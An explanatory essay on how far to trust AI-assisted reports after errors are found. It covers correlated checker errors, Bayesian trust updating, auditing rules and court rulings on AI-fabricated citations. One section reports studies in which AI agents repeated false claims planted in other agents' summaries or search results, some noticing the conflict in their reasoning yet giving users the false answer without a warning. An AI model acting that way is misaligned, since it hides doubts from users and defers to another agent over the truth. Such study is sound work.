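Two AI checkers can miss many of the same errors even if different companies made them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

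That correlation may not carry over to checking reports, but it gives an idea of how far off Pólya's formula could be. Suppose a report has 20 errors and two models each find 12. Independent models would share about seven of them, and the formula would give roughly the right total. With a correlation of 0.39, they would share about nine, and the estimate would be 12 × 12 / 9 = 16. They would have found 15 errors between them, so the reader would think one was left when there were five.

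Using the same model twice is worse. If both runs find the same 12 errors, the formula gives 12 × 12 / 12 = 12, which suggests that no errors are left, even though eight remain. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the extra runs found nothing new. The model that wrote the text is a poor choice for either checker. If it learned a wrong date in training and put it in the report, it will probably accept that date when it checks from memory.

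Checking against an outside record helps because the record does not share the model's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search to write reference entries for 931 real papers, and 50.9% of the entries were correct in every detail. When the models revised their entries in a separate step, using records from publishers' databases, the share rose to 78.3%. More than a fifth of the entries still contained an error.

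A second model is still worth using for the errors it finds, even if the overlap between the two models' findings is a bad guide to how many errors remain. In Litvak's test, the best single system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, while all the systems together found 93. Most of the models cost 30 cents a paper or less. However, combining them produces a longer list of complaints to go through. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments that didn't match one of the 100 errors were justified.

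### How well people check

Researchers have learned more about whether people check AI output than about how many errors they notice. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About three quarters of those who answered the question said they check AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other sources online. People may overstate how often they check, and "some of the time" could mean one answer in fifty.

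*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring survey results about references, based on 94 valid replies from researchers. Among authors, 41.5% admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly. If the figure for reviewers held generally and reviewers behaved independently, there would be a 45% chance that none of a paper's three reviewers had checked its references thoroughly. The survey is small, but it helps explain how fabricated references got past the reviewers at NeurIPS, since even an expert reviewer has zero sensitivity to errors in references they never look at.

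Even people who check can miss errors. One law firm's manual check, for example, missed a citation that a model had altered. How people check also affects what they catch. In the controlled study *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI-generated answers about a document. Some had only the full document, some also had passages that a search program had picked out, and some had explanations written by a language model. Both the passages and the explanations made people faster, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and notice fewer of the wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple questions, while the full document may be better for complex ones. A reader should therefore look at the source before reading an AI's explanation of why a claim is right.

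None of these studies gives a sensitivity that a reader could use in the formulas when a colleague checks a report. The practical way to get one is to plant errors.

### False alarms and borrowed summaries

An AI checker can reach a high sensitivity by flagging almost everything, so its false alarms matter too. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference-checking programs on 104 references, 33 of which had errors. RefChecker missed only one of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker missed 15 bad references and wrongly flagged 20 sound ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the sound ones, so its warnings in this test didn't help tell them apart, though it is designed for papers in one conference's format.

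At these rates, if a list of 40 references had one bad entry, RefChecker would flag about 20 sound references as well as the bad one. Someone has to look up all of them, and after dismissing a dozen false alarms may well dismiss the real one. Many false alarms come from treating a missing database record as proof that the reference was invented. The LePhantomCite test included 132 genuine citations that could not be found in the free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, compared with 25% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Overall, 76% of Claude Code's flags were correct, compared with 41% of GPT-5's, but Claude Code found only 63% of the planted errors, while GPT-5 found 84%.

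AI checkers are also vulnerable to errors in what they read. An AI agent with a long document to check may hand parts of it to other agents and rely on their summaries. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of errors in such summaries by asking 14 models to summarise three documents using another agent's five-sentence summaries, without the original text. The researchers had replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. On average, the models repeated the false claim 40% of the time. In cases where a model had given the correct information without the summary, it still repeated the false claim 27% of the time.

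The problem was worse in a test with questions about long documents, where false reports from a second agent determined the answer 95% of the time. It also affected larger models. When the researchers planted plausible false answers in web search results, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted them about half the time.

These models were answering questions and had not been asked to look for errors. Instructions to verify the material reduced the problem, so a model acting as a checker should do better than these figures suggest, and newer models may too. But some models questioned the false information in their written reasoning, and even stated the correct value, before giving the user the false one without a warning. A reader who sees only the final verdict would not learn of the doubt. It is safer to give the checker the original sources and ask it to list every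 conflict it finds, including those it thinks it has resolved.

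## How much to lower trust when an error is found

A wrong claim is usually easy to correct, but it is harder to decide what the error shows about the claims nobody has checked. Dietterich and the NeurIPS board gave very different answers, and neither gave a figure, but a reader can calculate one from stated assumptions.

An error should lower trust in the rest of a document to the extent that it reveals a *common cause*, a single fault in how the document was made that produces errors in several places. If an author is known to get exactly 1% of claims wrong, each independently of the others, a reader who finds a wrong date in one of her reports should correct it and still expect 1% of the other claims to be wrong. In practice, readers don't know the error rate in advance, so an error is evidence that the document was made carelessly, because errors are more likely in careless work than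 in careful work.

### One error in twenty checks

Suppose a 200-claim report was made in one of two ways. Either its author checked it and 0.5% of the claims are wrong, or nobody checked it and 10% are wrong. The reader starts out 90% sure that the author checked. The expected error rate is then

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%.

The reader checks 20 claims at random and finds one ordinary error, such as a wrong date. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares how likely this result is in each case. If a share p of the claims are wrong, the chance of exactly one error in 20 is 20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹. That is 9.1% for a checked report and 27.0% for an unchecked one, so the chance that nobody checked is now

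(0.1 × 27.0%) / (0.1 × 27.0% + 0.9 × 9.1%) ≈ 25%.

The expected error rate in the rest of the report doubles to 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 0.5%, or about 2.9%. The 180 unchecked claims would then contain about five errors on average, instead of between two and three. That average combines a three in four chance of about one error with a one in four chance of about 18.

The 19 correct claims keep the increase small. A wrong claim is 20 times as likely in an unchecked report as in a checked one, so finding one multiplies the odds that nobody checked the report by 20. Each correct claim multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.995, or about 0.90, and 19 of them reduce the factor of 20 to about 3. If the reader had tested only one claim and found it wrong, the chance that nobody checked the report would be 69%. With two errors in 20 claims tested, it would be 88%, and the expected error rate would be 8.9%.

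A fabricated reference is much stronger evidence that nobody checked the document. This example uses guessed rates: 0.02% of the references in checked documents are fabricated, and 3% in unchecked ones. If a reader looks up 20 references just to see whether the works exist, and one does not, the chance that nobody checked the document rises to about 90%. The expected error rate in the rest of the document rises to about 9%, or about 16 wrong claims in 180. With nine checked documents for every unchecked one, the guessed rates give an average of 0.32%, which is in line with the 0.21–0.39% that Zhao and colleagues found in three of their four archives.

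If the reader also confirms that the other 19 references are right in every detail, the chance falls to 71% and the expected error rate to 7.3%. Checks that find no errors should therefore restore some trust in the author, even after a serious error.

### Which assumptions matter

The next table returns to the ordinary error and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance that nobody checked | Expected error rate elsewhere |
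|---|---|---|
| No change | 25% | 2.9% |
| Starting chance of "not checked" is 1%, not 10% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Starting chance of "not checked" is 30% | 56% | 5.8% |
| Checked reports have 0.1% of claims wrong, not 0.5% | 60% | 6.1% |
| Checked reports have 1% wrong | 15% | 2.4% |
| Unchecked reports have 5% wrong, not 10% | 32% | 1.9% |
| Unchecked reports have 20% wrong | 7% | 1.8% |
| One error in 5 checks, not 20 | 60% | 6.2% |
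| One error in 40 checks | 4% | 0.9% |
| The checker notices only 60% of wrong claims | 42% | 4.5% |

How much one error should lower trust depends heavily on the reader's opinion before the check and on how many claims turned out to be right. It also depends on how rare such errors are in careful work. The error rate of unchecked reports has less effect, because a higher rate makes an unchecked report worse but also makes it less likely to have only one error in 20 claims. If 20% of the claims in unchecked reports are wrong, the reader should expect four errors in 20. Finding only one lowers the chance that nobody checked the report from 10% to 7%.

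For the same reason, a reader who finds one error in 40 checks can end up trusting the document more than before the check. The error rate the reader expects falls from 1.45% to 0.9%.

The figures in the last row are higher because the 19 clean checks count for less when the checker misses errors.

For a fabricated reference, the result depends heavily on how often a careful author ends up with one. If the rate in checked documents is 0.2% rather than 0.02%, the chance that nobody checked falls from 90% to 49%, and the expected error rate in the rest of the document is about 5%. Much of the dispute over such references is about this rate. In the comments on Jessica Hullman's post, one reader said the formatting accidents that the NeurIPS board had in mind were extremely rare, and suspected that most of the authors had simply told a model to write the text and provide references. Nobody seems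 to have measured how often each happens.

### When the error rate could be anything

Real documents do not come in only two kinds. A reader can instead allow for every possible error rate, using a *beta distribution* to describe how plausible each one is. The distribution has two settings, a and b, which work like the numbers of wrong and right claims the reader has already seen. The expected error rate is a/(a + b). After n more checks, k of which find an error, it becomes

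(a + k) / (a + b + n).

This is the beta-binomial rule. The arithmetic is simple because updating a beta distribution on a count of right and wrong results gives another beta distribution. The beta distribution is therefore "conjugate" to the binomial distribution, which describes such counts, as Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) note in *Formal models of source reliability*.

Setting a to 0.29 and b to 19.71 gives the same starting rate as before, 1.45%, and gives that starting opinion the weight of 20 earlier checks. One error in 20 new checks then raises the expected error rate to 1.29/40, or 3.2%, close to the 2.9% from the two-way example.

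Past checks of the same author's claims make the estimate more stable. If the reader has checked 400 of them and found six wrong, one error in 20 new checks raises the expected error rate only from 1.5% to 1.7% (7/420). This works only if the author still writes in the same way. A good record from before the author started using a generator is much weaker evidence about the new report.

A second error in the 20 checks raises the estimate to 5.7% under the beta-binomial rule and to 8.9% in the two-way example. The two-way version suits a reader who thinks authors either check their work or don't, and the beta-binomial rule suits one who thinks care comes in degrees. A drawback of the beta-binomial rule is that it treats all errors alike, so a fabricated reference counts for no more than a wrong date. To account for the kind of error, the reader has to consider what may have caused it.

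### Philosophers' models of unreliable sources

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with witnesses. Someone of unknown reliability says something surprising, and the listener has to decide how much to believe both the statement and the speaker. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model in 2003. A source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose statements have no connection with the truth. If r is the listener's trust in the source, h the probability that the claim is true, and c the chance that a randomiser would make the claim anyway, then after hearing it

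new trust = (h × r) / (h × r + (1 − r) × c).

Suppose the listener is 80% sure that the source is reliable, thinks the claim is 10% likely, and sets c at 0.5. After hearing the claim, the listener's trust in the source falls from 80% to 0.08/0.18, or 44%, while the probability they give the claim rises from 10% to 50%.

If the listener then looks the claim up and finds that it is false, h is 0 and trust falls to zero. Merdes and colleagues point out that a source that contradicts itself also loses all trust, however much it had before. This is close to the legal maxim "false in one thing, false in everything". Applying the maxim literally to documents would rule out nearly every long report, since even careful authors make mistakes. Bovens and Hartmann meant the model as an idealisation, and in it an untrusted source is merely uninformative, like a randomiser that answers yes-or-no questions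 with a coin toss and is still right half the time.

Erik Olsson's 2011 model allows every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong. Merdes and colleagues represent reliability with a beta distribution and start trust at about 67%. A claim that the listener thinks is only 10% likely then lowers trust to 55%, and a claim known to be false lowers it to 50%. This gradual fall in trust suits reports and briefs better.

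In both models, listeners can revise their trust without checking anything, by comparing what the source says with what they already believe. Merdes and colleagues tested this in simulations where listeners heard ten reports from a source, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. Listeners who started with no idea whether the claim was true and revised their trust formed hardly more accurate beliefs than one whose trust stayed fixed at about two thirds. They could not detect a consistent liar, because they began by trusting the source and then took its consistency as a sign of reliability. A reader who judges a report by how plausible it sounds has a similar problem, which looking up the claims avoids.

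A surprising claim can still be a reason to check. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money. The request is so improbable that the recipient suspects a scam. In their model, someone who does not fully trust a source replaces the stated probability of a message, σ, with a mixture,

τ × σ + (1 − τ) × ρ,

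where τ is the degree of trust and ρ is the probability of the message if the source does not work as described.

For example, a sound source might report a certain figure 20% of the time if it is true and 0.2% of the time if it is false. To a reader who trusts the source completely, the report is 100 times as likely if the figure is true as if it is false. If the reader has a 5% doubt that the source is sound, and thinks an unsound source would report the figure 1% of the time either way, the ratio falls to 79 to one. For a much rarer message, with probabilities of 0.2% and 0.002%, complete trust again gives 100 to one, but the same 5% doubt reduces the ratio to less than five to one. Even a little doubt about how a report was made therefore greatly weakens its most surprising claims.

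Bovens and Hartmann also model sources whose reliability depends on a shared background, the formal equivalent of a common cause. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) tested whether people reason this way, in two experiments with 100 participants each. The participants put the chance of a stock market crash within six months at about 30%, then read that an economist was certain it would happen. Their trust in the economist fell, then rose again when two more economists agreed.

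In the first experiment, some participants then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school, known for sloppy teaching, and their trust fell. It fell less among those who were told the school was excellent. In the second experiment, participants learned that the economists had shared a school but not whether it was good, and their trust again changed in the direction the model predicts.

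A document's claims correspond to the economists, and the editing session or the author's checking corresponds to the school. Madsen and colleagues tested only whether people's opinions moved in the right direction, so the results don't show whether people revise their trust by the right amount.

### What the error can and cannot reveal

How much an error lowers trust in the rest of a document should depend on how much more often it occurs in careless work than in careful work, not on how serious it is. A wrong total can ruin a report's conclusion and still be a slip that careful authors make. A leftover remark from a chatbot may do no harm to the content, but it is almost impossible to explain if someone read the page. If 2% of the names in checked reports are misspelled and 3% in unchecked ones, one misspelled name raises the chance that nobody checked the report only from 10% to 14%. A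 fabricated reference is much stronger evidence, because under the assumed rates the ratio between unchecked and checked reports is 150 to one instead of 1.5 to one.

An error is also weaker evidence about parts of the document that went through different steps. The 9% estimate after a fabricated reference rested on the assumption that an author who had neglected the references had neglected everything else too. If only half of such authors also neglect their data, and 0.5% of data claims are wrong when the author has not neglected them, the fabricated reference raises the expected error rate in the data from about 1% to 4.8%. If a comparison of versions shows that the generator worked only on the reference list, after the author had checked the data, trust in the data should fall even less.

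A commenter on Hullman's post describes a copy editor who put a major error into the second sentence of an influential paper. Copy editing was a separate step, done after the analysis was finished, so the error was a reason to reread everything the copy editor had changed but almost no reason to doubt the analysis. The commenter recommends asking a program for a list of suggested changes and making each one by hand. This keeps the program's mistakes out of the text unless the author accepts them, and a later reader can use the list to see where to check.

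### How auditors treat an error that seems isolated

Authors often say that an error was a one-off, and they may be right. Auditors have strict rules for accepting this explanation. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) defines an *anomaly* as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of the errors in the accounts, and IAASA kept this definition in its 2022 edition. An auditor may call an error an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances and with a high degree of certainty. The auditor must do extra tests to obtain evidence that the error does not affect the remaining items, rather than rely on a likely explanation of how it happened.

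Classing an error as an anomaly can greatly reduce the estimated number of errors. One wrong claim in 20 checked projects to ten in a report of 200. If the error is an anomaly, the auditor may leave it out of the projection, and the estimate falls to the one already found. Without a strict rule, anyone who wanted to approve the accounts could explain the errors away one at a time. Even a proven anomaly counts towards the total if nobody corrects it.

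In the two-way example, the chance that the author had checked the report was still 75% after one error. That falls well short of the high degree of certainty needed to call the error an anomaly, and a wrong date could be typical of the few errors that remain in a checked report. The example gives a total of about six errors, fewer than the auditor's ten, because it starts from a good opinion of the author, while the auditor's projection uses only the sample.

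An author could show that an error in a report is an anomaly by producing the versions from just before and just after the error appeared. Suppose the date on a table changed when someone exported the file, and a comparison shows that the export changed nothing else. The reader can then correct the date and trust the other claims as much as before. It isn't enough for the author to say that the export must have caused the error.

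If several errors have something in common, such as a location or a period of time, the FRC standard suggests finding and testing every item with that feature. In a mixed document, the common feature might be an editing session, a type of table or a source that the generator summarised. Testing those items is often better than lowering trust in everything equally, because it directs the extra checking to the parts that the cause affected.

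One commenter on Hullman's post would apply a similar rule to papers with fabricated references. The conference would reject the paper but could invite the authors to correct and resubmit it. The authors would have to remove any doubts about the rest of the paper. This seems fair, since they know how the reference got there and a reader can only guess.

### When the error was deliberate

Auditors treat fraud differently from error because fraud is intentional. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) is the Malaysian edition of the new international standard on fraud, and applies to accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It says that a fraud is "unlikely to be an isolated occurrence" because fraud involves an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, or some way of justifying the act to oneself. Those conditions usually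 last longer than a single entry in the accounts. For example, a manager who invents a sale to meet a target will probably still have a target to meet next month.

If an error turns out to be fraud, the auditor must also reconsider the reliability of evidence already accepted and of what managers have said. Even a small fraud can be significant if senior managers took part, because they may also have forged records or lied to the auditor. In one of the standard's examples, the auditor in charge doubts the managers' integrity and stops all work until the matter is resolved.

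In the two-way example, the error alone would have raised the chance that nobody checked to 69%, and the 19 correct claims brought it down to 25%. If the error turns out to be deliberate, and the reader confirmed those 19 claims using records that the same author supplied, the records may be false as well. The 19 checks are then weak evidence, and the chance goes back towards 69%. The category "not checked" also understates the problem with a deliberate deceiver, who may have checked the document carefully to make it convincing. Claims confirmed against independent records are still better evidence, but a deceiver may have put the false claims where readers are least able to check.

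An author whose paper contains a reference invented by a language model may have known and left it in, or may never have checked it, so the reference alone does not prove fraud. Carelessness can also cause errors elsewhere in the paper, but a careless author has no reason to hide them, so the reader can still count earlier checks as evidence. A reader who can't tell whether the author was dishonest or careless should recheck some claims against sources that the author did not provide.

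### How readers react

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, all of which found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not, even when no error had come to light. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the University of Arizona, where both researchers work. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

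Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. Trust fell less among people who thought AI was accurate.

In Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT rated their trust in him at 2.38 on average, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the people who saw no mention of AI trusted him more than the average person who saw that he had used ChatGPT.

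Participants who saw the disclosure thought the director was less committed and less authentic, and that his way of working was less typical. These impressions accounted for their lower trust. The experiment did not measure how many mistakes they expected in the letter.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one, and found that not every kind of disclosure lowered readers' trust. The study had only 40 participants, too few to measure small effects reliably.

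Applying the 18% fall that Ober reports to a 90% belief that the author checked would leave about 74%, almost the same as the 75% that remained after one error in 20 checks in the two-way example. People seem to lower their trust in someone for disclosing AI use about as much as they should for an actual mistake. The comparison is loose because the experiments measured willingness to rely on a person, which involves more than the accuracy of one document.

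Disclosure would justify such a fall only if it were about three times as common among authors who do not check their work as among those who do. That is hard to believe when an author volunteers that AI proofread the text, since such an author may well be more careful than average. It is easier to believe when someone else exposed the AI use, since an author who hid it may have hidden other things. A disclosure that a model supplied the references could justify an even larger fall in trust in them.

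The best-known experiments on trust after a visible error used forecasting programs instead of language models. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, an effect they called algorithm aversion. This was true even of people who had seen the algorithm do better than a human forecaster. Those people overreacted, because the algorithm's record was better than the human's even with its mistakes counted. An error should lower trust only if it suggests a higher error rate than the reader had expected.

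Readers could also react too little. None of these experiments measured how much people still trusted the rest of a document after seeing a fabricated reference in it. In the worked example, such a reference lowered the chance that the author had checked from 90% to about 10%. A reader who trusted the author only 16–20% less, as people in the disclosure experiments did, would still trust the document far too much.

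## How courts treat testimony and documents found false in part

A reader can lower their trust in a document by any amount, but a judge often has to either admit evidence or exclude it. English and American courts have had to make that choice about partly false evidence for more than three centuries. They no longer follow a general rule of rejecting all of it, though they still do so in some cases. Judges have aims besides finding the truth, such as discouraging carelessness, so they may exclude a document without believing its contents are wrong.

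### "False in one thing, false in everything"

English courts applied the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") in the treason trials of the late seventeenth century, and it is probably older. At first it was mandatory, so a witness who had lied about one matter counted as unreliable on all others. By the early nineteenth century, judges were telling juries they could draw this conclusion but did not have to. Lord Ellenborough explained in 1809 that someone who has lied under oath about one fact may still "feel the obligation of an oath" later.

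In *The Santissima Trinidad*, an 1822 dispute over captured cargo, the US Supreme Court stated a mandatory version of the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (false in one thing, false in everything). Justice Joseph Story limited it to facts that a witness could hardly get wrong by accident, such as the country of his own birth. A false statement about such a fact is almost certainly a lie. This limit helps in judging fabricated references. An expert may honestly misremember the year of an article, but one who swears to having read an article that does not exist is much less likely to have made an honest mistake. An expert who signed a reference list without looking at it may only have been careless.

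Most American courts now let the jury decide whether one false statement discredits the rest of a witness's testimony. At O. J. Simpson's murder trial, Judge Lance Ito told the jurors to distrust the other testimony of any witness who had been "willfully false in one material part" of it. The instruction did not cover innocent mistakes or lies about trivial matters.

John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence in the early twentieth century, thought the maxim worthless even in this form. Jurors already know that a person who lies once may lie again, so they don't need to be told that they may disbelieve the witness. An instruction that they must do so is bad advice, because liars also say many true things. He also thought lawyers mostly used the maxim to demand new trials over unimportant points.

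Judge Richard Posner made a similar complaint in 2007 in *Kadia v. Gonzales*, an immigration case in which the applicant had made small mistakes and exaggerated a little. He called the maxim a "discredited doctrine" based on "primitive psychology". Witnesses fumble and misspeak so often, he wrote, that few trials would reach a judgment if every slip were a reason to disbelieve everything. Following Wigmore, he separated innocent mistakes from slips that show a witness to be a liar, and noted that the latter need not concern the main point of the testimony. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an error's effect on trust depended on what it revealed about the source, not on how serious it was.

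The maxim survives in some American courts, notably in immigration cases, where the applicant's word is often the main evidence. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed judges to count a lie about one claim against another claim by the same applicant. The Second Circuit, in New York, had been more careful in *Siewe v. Gonzales* (2007), which counts a forged document against all evidence that depends on the applicant's credibility, but not against evidence that would be persuasive regardless of who presented it. Readers can apply the same distinction to a partly false document. A fabricated reference is a reason to doubt the author's account of unpublished interviews, but not a published census figure that the reader has looked up.

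### How much judges throw out over AI-generated citations

American judges have responded very differently when expert witnesses cite sources that an AI system invented or garbled. The strictest well-known ruling came in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against deepfakes in elections. The plaintiffs sought a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case went on. The state's attorney general opposed it with declarations, which are sworn written statements, from two professors. One of them, Jeff Hancock of Stanford University, had used GPT-4o to help draft his declaration, which cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

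Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's whole declaration in January 2025. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, she accepted that he had not cited the fake sources on purpose and that his statements might be accurate, and she did not dispute his expertise. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court".

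Some of the judge's reasons concern reliability. Hancock normally ran the citations in his academic articles through reference software but skipped that step here, so the court could no longer assume that he had taken his usual care. Other reasons would apply even if every sentence were true. Fake citations waste the other side's time and damage the courts' reputation, and she saw no reason to treat experts more gently than the lawyers whom other judges had punished. She also refused to consider a corrected version, which, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), only replaced the invented references with real ones.

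Provinzino kept the other declaration, by Jevin West of the University of Washington, although the same office had filed it and it covered many of the same topics. She distrusted everything Hancock had signed but did not extend that distrust to West. When she ruled on the injunction, she relied on West for most of the background on deepfakes.

The exclusion made no difference to the result. Provinzino refused the injunction on the same day because one plaintiff had no standing to sue and the other had waited too long. She wrote in the *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that the expert opinions were "largely irrelevant" to that decision. The appeals court affirmed it on the same two grounds in February 2026, according to the long extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The plaintiffs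 brought that appeal, and they had no reason to challenge an exclusion they had asked for. Lawyers and judges in later cases have quoted the line about shattered credibility, but no higher court has reviewed the ruling it comes from.

### One paragraph struck in *Concord v. Anthropic*

Four months later, a judge in California threw out much less. Music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and the two sides disagreed about how many records of conversations with Claude the company had to hand over. Anthropic filed a declaration by a data scientist, Olivia Chen, on how large a sample was needed. One of her references had a title and authors that did not exist.

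Anthropic's lawyer Ivana Dukanovic explained the mistake in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). A colleague had found a real article through Google, and Dukanovic asked Claude to format the citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors, and introduced smaller wording errors into two other citations. The firm's checkers opened the link, read the article and corrected the volume and page numbers, but missed the wrong title.

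Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen distinguished the citation error in *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) from *Kohls* because the cited article existed and a person had found it. She struck only the paragraph of the written declaration that relied on the citation (paragraph 9), but added that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration and was a factor in her conclusion. She also found it hard to see how anyone checking by hand could miss a completely different title.

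Paragraph 9 dealt with the margin of error, which largely determined the sample size. The two sides agreed on 95% confidence and an expected share, p, of 0.00006, or six records in 100,000. They measured the margin, e in the earlier sample-size formula, as a percentage of p. Anthropic's e was 25% of p, which gives about 1.02 million records, and the publishers' was 5% of p, which gives about 25.6 million. These are close to the 1 million and 25 million that the two sides wanted, according to *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic’s Olivia Chen’s declaration*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Van Keulen chose 11.3%, which gives 5 million.

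She based that figure partly on Chen's testimony. At the hearing, Chen had said that any margin from 10% to 50% would be valid, while the publishers' expert had said 5% to 25%. The ranges overlap from 10% to 25%, which corresponds to samples of between 1 and 6.4 million. So the judge removed the paragraph but used what the same witness had said about the same subject under questioning. She chose a figure near the publishers' end of the overlap, though the order doesn't separate the effect of Chen's lost credibility from the other factors she weighed, such as the burden on Anthropic.

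The publishers had wanted the whole declaration excluded, and they raised a problem that correcting the title would not have fixed. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) notes that the real article recommends a margin anywhere between 10% and 50%, whereas Anthropic had called 25% "widely accepted for extremely rare events". Dukanovic had said that the article was entirely consistent with Chen's figure. It is, since 25% falls within the range, but an article that recommends such a wide range is poor evidence that 25% is the accepted standard. A wrong title can therefore be a reason to reread the source, even when the source is real.

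Van Keulen's response seems about right on the evidence Dukanovic gave. All three citation errors came from one formatting step, after the lawyers had found the sources. That is a reason to check every citation Claude formatted, but only a weak reason to doubt Chen's statistics. The failed manual check is more worrying because the same people also checked the rest of the declaration.

### From cross-examination to losing the case

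A court can also admit testimony from an expert with many more false citations than Hancock. In litigation over contaminated blood-pressure drugs, a toxicologist named Sawyer used an AI tool to search for literature and then cited ten sources incorrectly, some of which did not exist. Thomas Vanaskie, a retired judge appointed by the court to help with the case, admitted Sawyer's opinions. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025), Vanaskie thought the opinions otherwise came from a reliable scientific method, though Sawyer might face questions about the citations at trial and his side might have to pay costs.

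The two sides disagreed about what the false citations supported. The plaintiffs said that most were in a two-page summary of background facts and that none affected the analysis of whether the drug caused harm. The defendants replied that the non-existent sources were the basis of Sawyer's opinion on causation, and that he had testified to taking wording directly from them. They also said that he had sworn he had read some of these sources, and later admitted that they were false. If the defendants were right, the case against Sawyer was much stronger than the case against Hancock, who admitted his errors promptly. The trial judge never settled the matter, because she had already ruled for the defendants on other grounds.

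*LeDoux v. Outliers*, in the federal court in Tacoma, Washington, is at the other extreme. *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (Mealey's, 2026) says the plaintiff is a nurse who claims the Army court-martialled her after she allegedly took tainted supplements. Her lawyer filed dozens of inaccurate citations. *Federal Court* (NWSidebar, 2026), an article on the state bar association's blog, reports that the lawyer did little to fix them after her opponents complained, and that a "corrected" filing still contained some of the same false citations. The court fined the lawyer $3,000 in July 2026.

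The expert reports also contained false citations. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* explains that the lawyer conceded she had helped prepare the reports and that two AI tools had produced the false citations, which the experts apparently did not check. In August the court excluded an expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires expert testimony to be reliable, and quoted the line from *Kohls*. That left the nurse with too little evidence to go to trial, and the court dismissed her case permanently.

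One lawyer's working habits seem to have caused the errors in at least five filings and in reports by different experts. That justified suspicion of everything she had handled, including reports with other people's names on them. The expert's opinion was not necessarily wrong, but nobody had shown that a person with the right knowledge had checked it, and a court can hardly decide a case on an opinion like that. The lawyer was fined, but the client's loss was much larger.

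Judges may also reject a document without doubting its substance. In *Buchanan v. Vuori*, a California judge struck a whole motion to approve a wage settlement because the plaintiff's lawyer had used AI to generate its case citations. *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (Maatman, Noelle and Underwood, 2026) reports that the judge also fined the lawyer $250 and referred the lawyer to the court's committee on professional conduct. The invented citations had no bearing on whether the settlement was fair to the workers, who had to wait longer because the motion was struck.

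Some parties give up on a damaged report before a judge rules on it. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes a Utah case in which the plaintiffs tried to replace their own expert while the defendants tried to have that expert excluded. The case ended before the court decided either request.

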